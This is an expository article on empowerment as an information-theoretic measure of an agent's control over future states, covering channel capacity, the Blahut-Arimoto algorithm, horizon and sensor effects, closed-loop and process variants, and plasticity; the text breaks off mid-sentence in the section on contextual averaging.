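# Formal measures of empowerment and how they depend on context and future states

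## What empowerment is and how it is calculated

Empowerment uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence the states it will later be in. An agent whose actions change nothing it can notice has 0 bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents and as a guess at what evolution may have built into animals. Researchers have since used it to steer simulated robots, to evaluate agents built on language models, and as an objective for machines that assist people.

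Empowerment is attractive because it can be calculated without specifying the agent's goals. The calculation requires a description of the agent's possible actions and what tends to follow from them. It also requires choices about how far ahead to look, which outcomes to treat as different, and which situation to start from. Each choice corresponds to a specific part of the definition and can change the result considerably.

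### Agents, actions and states

Suppose a woman stands in front of two switches, one for the hall lamp and one for the lamp on the stairs. She is the agent. An action is something the agent can do at a given moment, and here she has four: leave both switches down, raise only the left one, raise only the right one, or raise both. The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including which lamps are on and whether a fuse has blown. A sensor is whatever gives the agent information about the state, in this case her eyes. A sensor reading usually contains less than the full state (she can see the lamps but not the fuse).

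A transition probability is the chance that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 if the wiring is sound, but some lie in between if there is a loose contact. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and it may involve chance. For example, the agent could switch on both lamps every evening, or toss a coin to decide what to do with the stair lamp.

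Empowerment depends on the actions, the transition probabilities and the sensor, but not on the policy. A woman who always switches on both lamps has the same empowerment as one who tosses a coin to decide, because both have the same switches available.

### Where the idea came from

Designers of artificial agents usually write a utility function, a rule that scores each situation, for one task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that somebody has to design and adjust such a function for each case, and looked for one that would work for any agent with sensors and some means of acting. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, describes the biological side of the problem. A single wrong move can kill an animal, populations are small, and death gives evolution too little feedback to shape a separate response to every situation. An animal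 would do better with a local signal that identifies promising situations before anything goes wrong.

Their candidates for such a signal were the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that all three reflect the options available to the organism. More sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets the person do more things. Similarly, Othello players improved sharply when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this research, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, and they decide this without working through the possible courses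 of their lives.

Maximising empowerment means keeping one's options open, other things being equal. Salge and colleagues present the idea that animals do this as a hypothesis, and it remains one. They also point out a limit on its use in machines, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a goal state that offers few options.

Measuring an agent's options means counting only the outcomes that it can bring about at will and tell apart afterwards. Counting its available actions would not work, because many actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. For example, an agent has no control if it has a hundred actions but they all lead to the same perceived outcome.

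### Mutual information and channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment using Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948. In that theory, a sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal that noise may have altered. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. Its action is the signal sent, its later sensor reading is the signal received, and everything in between, including the agent's body, the wiring and the weather, is the channel.

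Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, given the probabilities with which both occur. For an action A and a later reading S it is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions and readings, p(s | a) is the chance of reading s after action a, and p(s) is the chance of reading s when one averages over the actions. The fraction in brackets compares how likely an outcome is once the action is known with how likely it was beforehand. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the sum comes to nothing.

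The same quantity has a second form that is often easier to work with:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome that is certain. So mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. It can be low because the outcome never varies, as in a hallway with a blown fuse, or because the outcome varies independently of the action, as in a hallway where the lamp flickers at random regardless of the switch.

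Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the most favourable case:

C = max I(A; S), with the maximum over all action probabilities p(a).

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce, and it depends only on the channel. In communications engineering, it is the highest rate at which messages can be sent reliably over many uses of the channel. An agent in a particular state may act there only once, so a different interpretation is more useful for empowerment. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe the value as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that the agent can induce. If capacity is measured in bits, two raised to the power of the capacity gives that number.

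The probabilities p(s | a) must describe causes, not mere correlations. If the woman always switches on the lamp at dusk, an observer who only keeps records will find that the position of the switch predicts the darkness outside very well, even though she has no influence over the sunset. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action from outside, independently of everything else, and observing what follows. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) illustrate this by describing an agent whose controller is removed, leaving the "empty shell" of its body, which is then fed random actions unconnected with anything else in the world. Any trace of that randomness that later appears in the sensors must have got there through the actions.

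### The n-step definition

Many actions take a while to matter, so the definition covers sequences. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum over p(a₁, …, aₙ).

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the n actions, starting from s, Sₙ is the state or sensor reading after the last action, and n is the horizon. The calculation treats each sequence as a single action, which the agent chooses in advance and carries out without adjusting to what happens along the way. Closed-loop versions let later actions respond to what has happened so far. Contextual versions take account of what the agent knows about its situation. Both 2005 papers mention that such knowledge can raise the capacity, but they don't develop the point.

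When actions have no random effects, each sequence of actions has one outcome, so H(S | A) is 0. Empowerment is calculated by making every reachable outcome equally likely, which gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In the hallway with sound wiring, four actions give four patterns of light, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The first paper used an infinite grid of squares. At each step, the agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and its sensor reads its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. For n = 5 that is 61 squares, which gives log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits of empowerment. The great majority of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible five-action sequences are redundant, because left-then-up, for example, ends on the same square as up-then-left.

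Noise brings the value down. Suppose there is a single lamp and a faulty relay that does the opposite of what the switch commands one time in five. By symmetry the best choice is to use both positions equally often, so the outcome carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the action still leaves

H(0.2) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

If the relay works four times out of five and does the opposite otherwise, the capacity is about 0.28 bits, or 1.2 effective options, a steep fall from the 1 bit of a switch that always works. If it does the opposite half the time, the lamp has no relation to the switch and the capacity is 0, the same as with a blown fuse. If it does the opposite every time, the capacity is 1 bit again, because the switch still fully determines whether the lamp is on.

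Influence that an agent cannot sense does not count towards its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control does not exist from the patient's point of view. Similarly, if one of the two switches in the hallway worked a lamp in the neighbour's attic, the woman could still cause four different states of the world, but she would perceive only two different outcomes, so her empowerment would be 1 bit instead of 2.

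The same effect appears when a box is added to the grid. When the agent can both push and see the box, empowerment with a horizon of five rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. When the agent can push the box but not see it, the physics is the same, but empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as it would be without the box.

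Measuring empowerment through the agent's sensor readings is a choice, and Klyubin and colleagues defended it as the natural one for an agent that has only its own sensors to go by. They recognized that what the agent senses determines whether two actions count as the same. Turning a page with the left hand is the same act as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different act if the feeling in the hands counts too. Later authors often choose differently. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the underlying state instead of the sensor reading because they want to measure the agent's true influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps a sensor in the formula and uses it to select the parts of the future state that the agent is supposed to care about.

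### Why the actions are not simply taken as equally likely

The maximisation is necessary because mutual information calculated with equal action probabilities, though easier to compute, can understate the agent's options. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent has two distinct options, so the capacity is 1 bit. If it picks actions with equal probability, however, it reaches the common state 99 times out of 100, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits because the outcome is nearly certain. The maximising probabilities give half the weight to the action that leads to the other state and divide the rest among the remaining 99.

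Cases like this example are common at longer horizons. Jung and colleagues worked through a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap that the agent can never leave. From a neighbouring state, the agent has two clearly different choices at every horizon, so the capacity is always 1 bit. If actions are equally likely, the value also starts at 1 bit but falls with each step, reaching 0.19 bits at five steps. By then there are 32 action sequences and most end in the trap, so choosing among them at random rarely leads to the other outcome. An agent guided by this value, which is easier to compute than the capacity, would conclude that its options were shrinking when they were not.

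Capacity assumes an agent that chooses its actions perfectly. This is deliberate, because the agent in question is a body without a controller, so it has no habits to average over. An even spread over actions is less neutral than it seems, because it depends on how one divides behaviour into actions. Adding 99 buttons that all do the same thing as an existing one changes the mutual information under an even spread but not the capacity.

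### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In a world without noise, counting the reachable outcomes is enough. When the noise is symmetrical, as with the faulty relay, one can guess the best action probabilities. In general there is no formula for them, so one has to search. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto found independently. Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, described it as a mapping from one set of input probabilities to another that converges when applied repeatedly. Applied to empowerment, it runs as follows.

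1. Give every action, or every action sequence, a starting probability. Equal shares are usual.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur with these probabilities: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a), summed over the actions.
3. For each action, work out how much its outcomes differ from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / q(s) ], summed over the outcomes. An action whose results look just like the average gets 0.
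4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
5. Recalculate q(s) and d(a) with the new probabilities. The average of d(a), weighted by those probabilities, is the current estimate of the capacity. Repeat from step 4 until the estimate hardly moves.

Each round raises the probability of actions with distinctive results and lowers the probability of actions that duplicate others. At the end, all actions with nonzero probability have the same d(a). This value is the capacity, and changing the probabilities further cannot increase it. Salge and colleagues warn that every starting probability must be above 0, because step 4 only multiplies, so a probability of 0 would stay at 0.

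A lamp with a loose contact illustrates the procedure. "Off" always gives darkness, while "on" gives light half the time. If each action has probability 0.50, light occurs a quarter of the time. Then d is 0.42 for "off" and 0.21 for "on", and the mutual information is the average of the two, 0.311 bits. Step 4 moves weight towards "off" because its result is certain. The probability of "on" falls to 0.46, and the estimate rises to 0.317 bits. Another round gives 0.44 and 0.320 bits. The values settle at a probability of 0.40 for "on" and a capacity of 0.322 bits, which is only slightly more than equal probabilities give.

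The agent with 100 actions needs only one round. At the start, the common outcome has a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01, so step 4 multiplies the weight of each action that leads to the common outcome by 1/0.99 and the weight of the one action that leads to the rare outcome by 100. Each group then has a total weight of 1, which the division reduces to one half, giving a capacity of 1 bit.

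The estimate never falls from one round to the next. *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence* (Yu, 2009) presents variants that converge faster while keeping this property and the method's simplicity.

### Large problems

The main obstacle is the number of action sequences, not the speed of convergence. The algorithm needs a row of probabilities for every sequence, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). Five actions and a horizon of ten steps make almost 10 million sequences for a single starting state, and an agent comparing states has to repeat the whole calculation for each one. If the states are continuous, like the angle of a joint, the sums in steps 2 and 3 become integrals. Jung and colleagues estimated these by random sampling, which takes computation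 that grows with the square of the number of sequences, and kept to horizons of about three to five steps. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt judged that approach too slow for a robot to use while it is moving, and replaced the sampling with approximate formulas for bell-shaped distributions.

More recent methods mostly calculate a lower bound rather than the exact value. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) traces this approach to work by Mohamed and Rezende in 2015. These methods train a neural network to predict which actions led to a given outcome. If it predicts well, the outcome must contain a lot of information about the actions, and the network's success rate gives a lower bound on the mutual information between them. However, a low value can mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network predicts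 badly.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) have taken this furthest in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Their agent first learns a set of skills, which are short policies with recognisably different results. How well the skill can be identified from its results gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where the skills begin. A second policy then learns to move towards states where this bound is high. In Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, agents trained this way made tools and built shelters at night, when enemies appear, without being rewarded for either. This is better evidence than the early grid-world experiments that seeking empowerment can produce sensible behaviour in a complicated setting. But it is not known how close the bound is to the true empowerment, so the result does not show how the agents would have behaved if guided by the exact value.

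### Three things that are easy to confuse

The word "empowerment" is used in connection with three different things: the action probabilities that achieve the capacity, the policy of an agent that seeks states with high empowerment, and the influence that an agent actually exerts. Jung and colleagues illustrate high empowerment with a goalkeeper facing a penalty, an example that also helps distinguish the three. Because he knows nothing about the kicker, the goalkeeper stands in the middle of the goal, where he can reach either side.

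Suppose the goalkeeper can dive left, dive right or stay in the middle, and that these three options are distinguishable. His empowerment there is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, achieved by giving each option a probability of one third. These probabilities are used to calculate his empowerment, not to recommend that he dive at random. Salge and colleagues state that the capacity-achieving distribution differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent uses to choose its actions, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising policy as a device for scoring a state, not a model of what the person will do. Klyubin and colleagues probably contributed to confusion between the two distributions when they wrote in their 2005 papers that an agent should follow the maximising distribution in order to inject the most information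 into its sensors. That applies only if the agent aims to inject information, which an agent that wants to be in a good position has no reason to do.

An agent with an empowerment-seeking policy walks to the middle of the goal. Empowerment itself, as Karl and colleagues point out, only scores the current state, so the agent needs a further rule to choose its actions. The simplest rule is to predict the next state for each action and take the action that leads to the highest score. A more far-sighted rule treats the score as a reward and maximises its sum over time. Such an agent may well reach the best spot and then only hold that position.

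Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy it actually follows, without maximising over action probabilities. It can equal the channel capacity but never exceed it. If the goalkeeper always dives left, his effective empowerment is 0 bits because his action never varies, although his empowerment is still 1.58 bits. If he dives left or right with equal probability, his effective empowerment is 1 bit.

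Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit the distinction between capacity and effective empowerment to Philippe Capdepuy, who called the latter "actualized" empowerment, and note that recent work does not always make it. They demonstrate it with a simulated robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The robot goes up to the summit when trained to seek states with high capacity, but learns a set of different routes down when trained to maximise effective empowerment. It therefore matters which objective an author means by "empowerment maximisation". *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase for a policy trained both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high.

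A practical advantage of effective empowerment is that researchers can estimate it from records of what an agent did. Song and colleagues do this for agents built on language models. They calculate the mutual information between a single action and the state a random number of steps later, given the current state, and average over the states that the agent visits. On small text-based games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the two methods ranked states similarly, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When they made the games harder, for instance by using five disks instead of three in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and the agents' average reward also fell. Because the maximum depends only on the puzzle, the gap provides information about the agent.

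The figure also depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is, which is different from its skill. By this formula, a flawless player who always makes the same move in a given position has an effective empowerment of 0. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the goals changed from run to run, so a capable agent had reason to act differently in the same state. The measure could reflect the agent's ability only because of this variation.

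## How the choice of future states changes the measure

Calculating an agent's control over future states requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, which features distinguish one outcome from another, and whether to count only the final state or the whole path to it. Each choice can change which of two states has higher empowerment, and therefore which one an agent seeking high empowerment would move toward.

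### How far ahead to look

Suppose a woman in a house can go through one door per step or stay where she is. The landing has doors to three cupboards, which lead nowhere else. The passage has one door, to a hall that opens onto eight other rooms. With a horizon of one step, she can reach four places from the landing (the landing itself and the cupboards), which is 2 bits, and two from the passage, which is 1 bit. With a horizon of two steps, she can still reach only four places from the landing, but she can reach ten from the passage, or 3.32 bits, so the passage now ranks above the landing.

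Klyubin and colleagues give a biological example of the same reversal. A predator that chases its prey uses time and energy, which lowers its empowerment over the next few moments. If it catches and eats the prey, it lives longer, so the chase raises its empowerment over a long horizon.

Empowerment often grows slowly as the horizon lengthens. In the open grid of the 2005 paper, the squares reachable in n steps form a diamond of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, so empowerment is roughly 1 + 2 log₂ n bits. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about 2 bits, whatever its original length. Empowerment is 5.93 bits at five steps, 7.79 at ten and 9.72 at twenty. The number of action sequences grows fivefold with every step, but most sequences end on a square that another sequence also reaches. If each ended on a different square, empowerment would rise by log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step. In a grid with more dimensions,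 the factor 2 before log₂ n becomes the number of dimensions, but the growth is still logarithmic.

An object that the agent can manipulate multiplies the possible outcomes, whereas a longer horizon extends the edge of the diamond. If one square has a lamp switch, any final position that leaves time for a detour to the switch can be reached with the lamp either on or off. If this were true of every position, the switch would add a full bit, as much as the agent would gain by walking with a horizon about 40 per cent longer. The switch adds nothing while it is out of reach, so empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to reach it. The pushable box in the 2005 grid world raised five-step empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, a value that an empty grid reaches only at ten steps.

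Jung and colleagues show how the horizon limits which places affect empowerment in a standard test problem, where a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger and drop him at one of four marked places. They calculated three-step empowerment for the problem's 500 states and plotted values between about 2.2 and 4.0 bits. A waiting passenger raises the value of his own square and of squares up to two steps away, since two moves and a pick-up use exactly three steps. He has no effect on squares three steps away. When he is in the taxi, the value rises around his destination instead. Empowerment is therefore higher near the places that matter for the taxi's job, even though the calculation includes no description of the job, but this effect extends only two squares from them.

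A horizon can also be too long. In a finite world without noise, where the agent can stay put and can get from any state to any other, a long enough horizon lets it reach every state from wherever it starts. Every state then has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of states, so the measure gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another.

### The cart-pole study

The best-known early test of empowerment outside grid worlds is in the 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a controller can only push the cart left or right. Engineers normally set the explicit goal of keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues left this goal out.

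Their simulated agent had two actions, a push of 10 newtons in either direction, each lasting 0.06 seconds. They calculated empowerment for sequences of ten pushes, so the horizon was 0.6 seconds and there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. After the last push, the sensor read only the angle of the pole, sorted into 101 equal bins from flat on one side to flat on the other. Each bin covered a little under 2 degrees, and the number of bins capped empowerment at log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. Because the system is very sensitive to its starting point, they averaged the effects of each sequence over 625 slightly different starts.

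When the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest if the pole is vertical. Empowerment decreases, with small irregularities, as the pole leans further, and at a certain angle it drops abruptly to 0. Beyond that angle the agent's pushes are too weak to prevent the fall, so the pole ends up flat whatever the agent does.

If the pole may start in motion, the highest values belong instead to states in which it leans to one side while swinging quickly back towards the vertical. These values exceed that of the motionless upright pole by 0.07 bits, because ten pushes from there can produce a slightly larger variety of angles. An experimenter can place the system in such a state by hand, but no strategy lets the agent reach one. Klyubin and colleagues compare these states to Garden of Eden states in dynamical systems, which have no predecessor.

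At each step, the controller took the push that led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment. This produced ordinary pole balancing, even though the controller contained no representation of a plan to balance the pole and never looked more than eleven steps ahead.

The greedy controller's success depended on comparing only states that its next push could produce, which excluded the top-scoring states. The formula measures what could follow from a given starting state, regardless of whether anything leads to that state. Someone who picked the highest-scoring state on the empowerment map would have picked one that never occurs in a running system. The mistake would be minor in this case, since 0.07 bits amounts to about 5 per cent more effective outcomes, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the gap is always so small. Anyone who uses empowerment to compare whole situations or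 designs, and not just next actions, needs separate information about which states occur.

### Which features of the future count

The cart-pole controller balanced the pole partly because its sensor read the pole's angle. If the sensor had read only the cart's position, letting the pole fall would barely have reduced the agent's empowerment, because the cart can move almost as freely with the pole lying on it. The experimenters gave the agent no goal, but their choice of sensor determined which differences between future states counted toward its empowerment.

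How finely a sensor distinguishes states can matter as much as what it senses. For example, one room might have three lamps, each with its own switch, while another has one lamp and a radio whose volume knob has sixteen settings. The first room offers eight patterns of light, or 3 bits of empowerment. The second offers 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, to someone who can only tell loud from quiet, and 2 × 16 = 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, to someone who can hear all sixteen levels. The room with the radio therefore gives less empowerment than the first room to one listener and more to the other.

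Without noise, measuring future states more finely can raise empowerment without limit. Suppose an agent can slide a pointer to any position on a rail 100 centimetres long. If the sensor reads whole centimetres, there are 101 positions and empowerment is 6.66 bits. If it reads millimetres, there are 1,001 positions and empowerment is 9.97 bits, although the agent has gained no new ability that matters. With a fixed number of action sequences, empowerment has an upper limit, but Jung and colleagues point out that it reaches that limit everywhere if every sequence leads to a distinct outcome, however slight the difference. A perfectly precise reading of the pole's angle would give 10 bits for almost any state in which the 1,024 sequences still make some difference, and the preference for the upright pole would vanish.

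Noise limits empowerment, however finely the rail is marked. If each reading of the pointer is off by a random amount of up to 5 centimetres either way, only positions at least 10 centimetres apart are certain to look different. There are eleven such positions, so empowerment is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. For this reason, Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to simulations that have none, and they regard it as a model of limited precision in the agent's actions or senses.

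Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, express the dependence in a formula. For small actions and noise that follows a bell curve, empowerment is a sum of terms of the form

½ log₂(1 + ρσ),

one for each independent direction in which the agent can push the later state. Here σ is the share of the agent's limited power that goes into that direction, and ρ is how strongly the later state responds, relative to the noise. When the response is much larger than the noise, halving the typical size of the noise quadruples ρ and adds almost 1 bit for each direction. The amount of observation noise is therefore a choice of resolution, and a figure in bits for a continuous system means little unless the author reports it.

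Even at a sensible resolution, the measure counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so sixteen volume levels count for as much as sixteen different places to live.

### The endpoint or the whole course

The standard formula uses only the state after the last action, so it favours lasting effects. Using the whole sequence of states instead gives equal credit to effects that leave no trace. Suppose the horizon is three steps. In one situation, the woman has a bell that rings only while she presses the button. In another, she must immediately go through one of four doors, which then locks behind her. After three steps, the bell is either ringing or silent, which gives 1 bit, while she may be in any of four rooms, which gives 2 bits. If the whole sequence counts, she can produce eight different patterns of ringing, or 3 bits, and the doors still give only 2.

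Tiomkin and colleagues include both versions in a family of measures called generalized empowerment. It has separate settings for the number of steps during which the agent acts, the gap before observation begins, and the last step observed. In the original measure, the agent acts at every step and only the last state is observed. In another case, the agent takes a single action and all the states that follow are observed.

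They compared these two, along with a third version that uses a single action and only the last state, on a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor could exert only about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With a horizon of half a second, all three measures led to the pendulum standing upright, the original in about 13 seconds and the other two in about 10. The measures agree because all three depend on how strongly small pushes affect what follows, and that sensitivity is greatest near the upright position. The choice between the endpoint and the whole course hardly mattered here, but it does matter when the effects of an action fade or cancel out before the last reading, as they do with the bell.

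### Acting blind and acting on what one sees

Engineers call the n-step formula open loop because it assumes the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, each action may depend on what the agent has seen so far. The terms describe the imagined action sequences used to score a state. An agent may keep observing the world as it acts, as the cart-pole controller did before every push, and still compare scores computed from sequences fixed in advance.

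Empowerment computed over action sequences fixed in advance can miss nearly all of an agent's control. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and a woman has two chances to press it. Between those chances, a faulty relay toggles the lamp with probability one half. Whatever presses she plans in advance, the lamp ends up lit with probability one half, so her open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If she can look at the lamp after the relay acts and before her second chance, she can choose whether it ends up on or off, which gives her 1 bit of control.

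*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world where switching from open-loop to closed-loop policies reverses the ranking of states. When an agent follows a blind sequence of actions from the centre of the grid, its risk of being reset grows rapidly with the length of the sequence. Open-loop empowerment at the centre therefore falls as the sequence gets longer, and the state with the highest value is inside a corridor in one corner. With closed-loop policies, the number of places the agent can reach from the centre grows with the square of the horizon, and the centre has the highest empowerment. The paper concludes that one should not use blind sequences even to measure empowerment.

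Feedback also creates a problem for the measurement. If the woman opens her umbrella whenever it rains, her actions and the weather have a lot of mutual information, and none of it is influence on the weather. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this part. For actions A and observations O it is

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

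For each observation, the formula counts the information that the actions up to that point provide about it beyond what earlier observations provide. It never counts information that an action carries about earlier observations. Massey and Massey later proved that the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from earlier observations to actions. In the umbrella case, all of the mutual information is directed from earlier observations to actions.

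According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy brought feedback into the definition of empowerment in his 2011 doctoral thesis. He defined empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any closed-loop policy can achieve. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues extend the definition so that the actions and observations can come from different stretches of time.

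They also state that Capdepuy's version reduces to the 2005 measure when the agent acts blind. This is true only if the earlier observations add no information about the actions beyond what the last one gives. For a blind agent, directed information equals the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations. In the bell example, directed information is 3 bits, while the 2005 measure is 1 bit. Switching to directed information therefore allows for feedback and also counts the earlier observations, so a higher value need not be due to feedback.

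### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted a closed-loop measure that still concerns the endpoint. With n actions from state s, their definition is

E(s) = max I(Sₙ ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ | s),

where the maximum is over all policies that let each action depend on the actions and readings before it. In words, process empowerment is how much the history of actions and intermediate readings can tell about the final state when the agent acts so as to make this as large as possible. They calculate it with an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that adjusts a separate policy for every time step.

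The main example is a small grid where a windy bridge, three squares long, leads from a cramped area on the left to a spacious one on the right, with water on both sides. The wind blows the agent to a random neighbouring square 30 per cent of the time. An agent that falls into the water can do nothing more, so its empowerment there is 0. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because many action sequences chosen in advance end in the water, so an agent that always moves towards higher values stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so an agent that follows it crosses. Without wind the two measures are equal, since the actions alone determine every state along the way. As the wind gets stronger, both measures fall and the gap between them widens.

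In two further tests, a preset rule chose some of the agent's actions and empowerment determined the rest. In the first, the rule pushed the agent along a hallway toward a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Open-loop and process empowerment both steered it around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did so at a noise level of 20 per cent. In the second, the agent moved around a circular racetrack, and the rule sometimes drove it off the track. At 25 per cent noise, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment kept the agent going. Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small worlds to bring out the difference between the measures, so the results show that open-loop empowerment can fail badly but not how often it does. They also acknowledge that it has worked well in many settings where noise disrupts the agent's actions only gradually.

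A more serious problem is that process empowerment measures more than the agent's influence. The history includes the intermediate readings, so any random event that the agent sees and that affects the final state adds to the total. Suppose a lamp randomly turns on or off for good after the first step, and the woman's button does nothing. She has no influence over the lamp, but her process empowerment is 1 bit because she can predict the lamp's final state exactly from what she saw at the first step. The table compares the three formulas on this lamp, the lamp with the faulty relay, and the bell.

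| Situation | Open-loop, endpoint only | Directed information | Process empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with a faulty relay, two steps | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lamp set by chance, dead button, two steps | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Bell that rings while pressed, three steps | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that a purer version would leave the intermediate readings out of the quantity and use them only to guide the actions, but they do not yet have a comparably simple algorithm for it. Until someone separates the contribution of the agent's observations from that of its actions, part of the widening gap on the windy bridge may come from the agent observing the wind.

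### Plasticity and the limit on having both

Directed information can also be measured the other way, from what an agent observes to what it does next. Abel and colleagues call this quantity plasticity. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed script has a plasticity of 0. The formalism treats both the agent and the environment as rules that produce the next signal from the history so far, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only what the other does, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

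Their main theorem limits the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured in the same environment over the same period. The Masseys' law divides the information shared by actions and observations into these two parts, and the total cannot exceed what either sequence can carry. With ten actions and ten observations, each with two possible values, the limit is 10 bits. If the agent's actions account for 7 bits of what it observes, its observations can account for at most 3 bits of what it does.

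The paper gives the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse has the most to learn but no influence over the light. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse can learn nothing about the random process. From left to right, the mouse gradually gains influence and has less to learn.

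"Empowerment" in this theorem means effective empowerment, not channel capacity. In the faulty relay example, if the woman always wants light, she presses at her second chance only when the lamp is off. Her action depends entirely on what she saw, so her plasticity is 1 bit. The lamp is lit at the end every time, so her effective empowerment is 0 bits. If she presses at random, her plasticity is 0 bits and her effective empowerment is 1 bit. The channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, although by any ordinary standard she controls the lamp better in the first.

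Abel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment. This is weaker than their claim that plasticity strictly determines which levels of empowerment the agent can achieve. An agent can't have a great deal of both, but one well below the limit can gain either without losing any of the other. The limit also applies only within a single stretch of time, and they point out that an agent could alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

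## Empowerment with and without knowledge of the situation

Most of the values calculated so far are for a single, known starting state. But an agent may not know its exact state, and a designer adding a sensor to a robot has to consider everywhere the robot may use it. Both need one figure that covers many situations. Klyubin and colleagues, in their 2008 paper, distinguished averaging over the situations before finding the channel capacity from averaging afterwards, and the two methods can give very different results.

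### Averaging before or after finding the capacity

A context is a variable that describes the agent's situation, such as which house a woman is in or whether a fuse has blown. Let p(c) be the probability of context c, and p(s | a, c) the probability that action a leads to outcome s in that context.

Context-free empowerment is the capacity of the averaged channel

p(s | a) = Σ p(c) p(s | a, c), summed over the situations.

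It describes an agent that has no information about its situation. Contextual empowerment is the average of the separate capacities,

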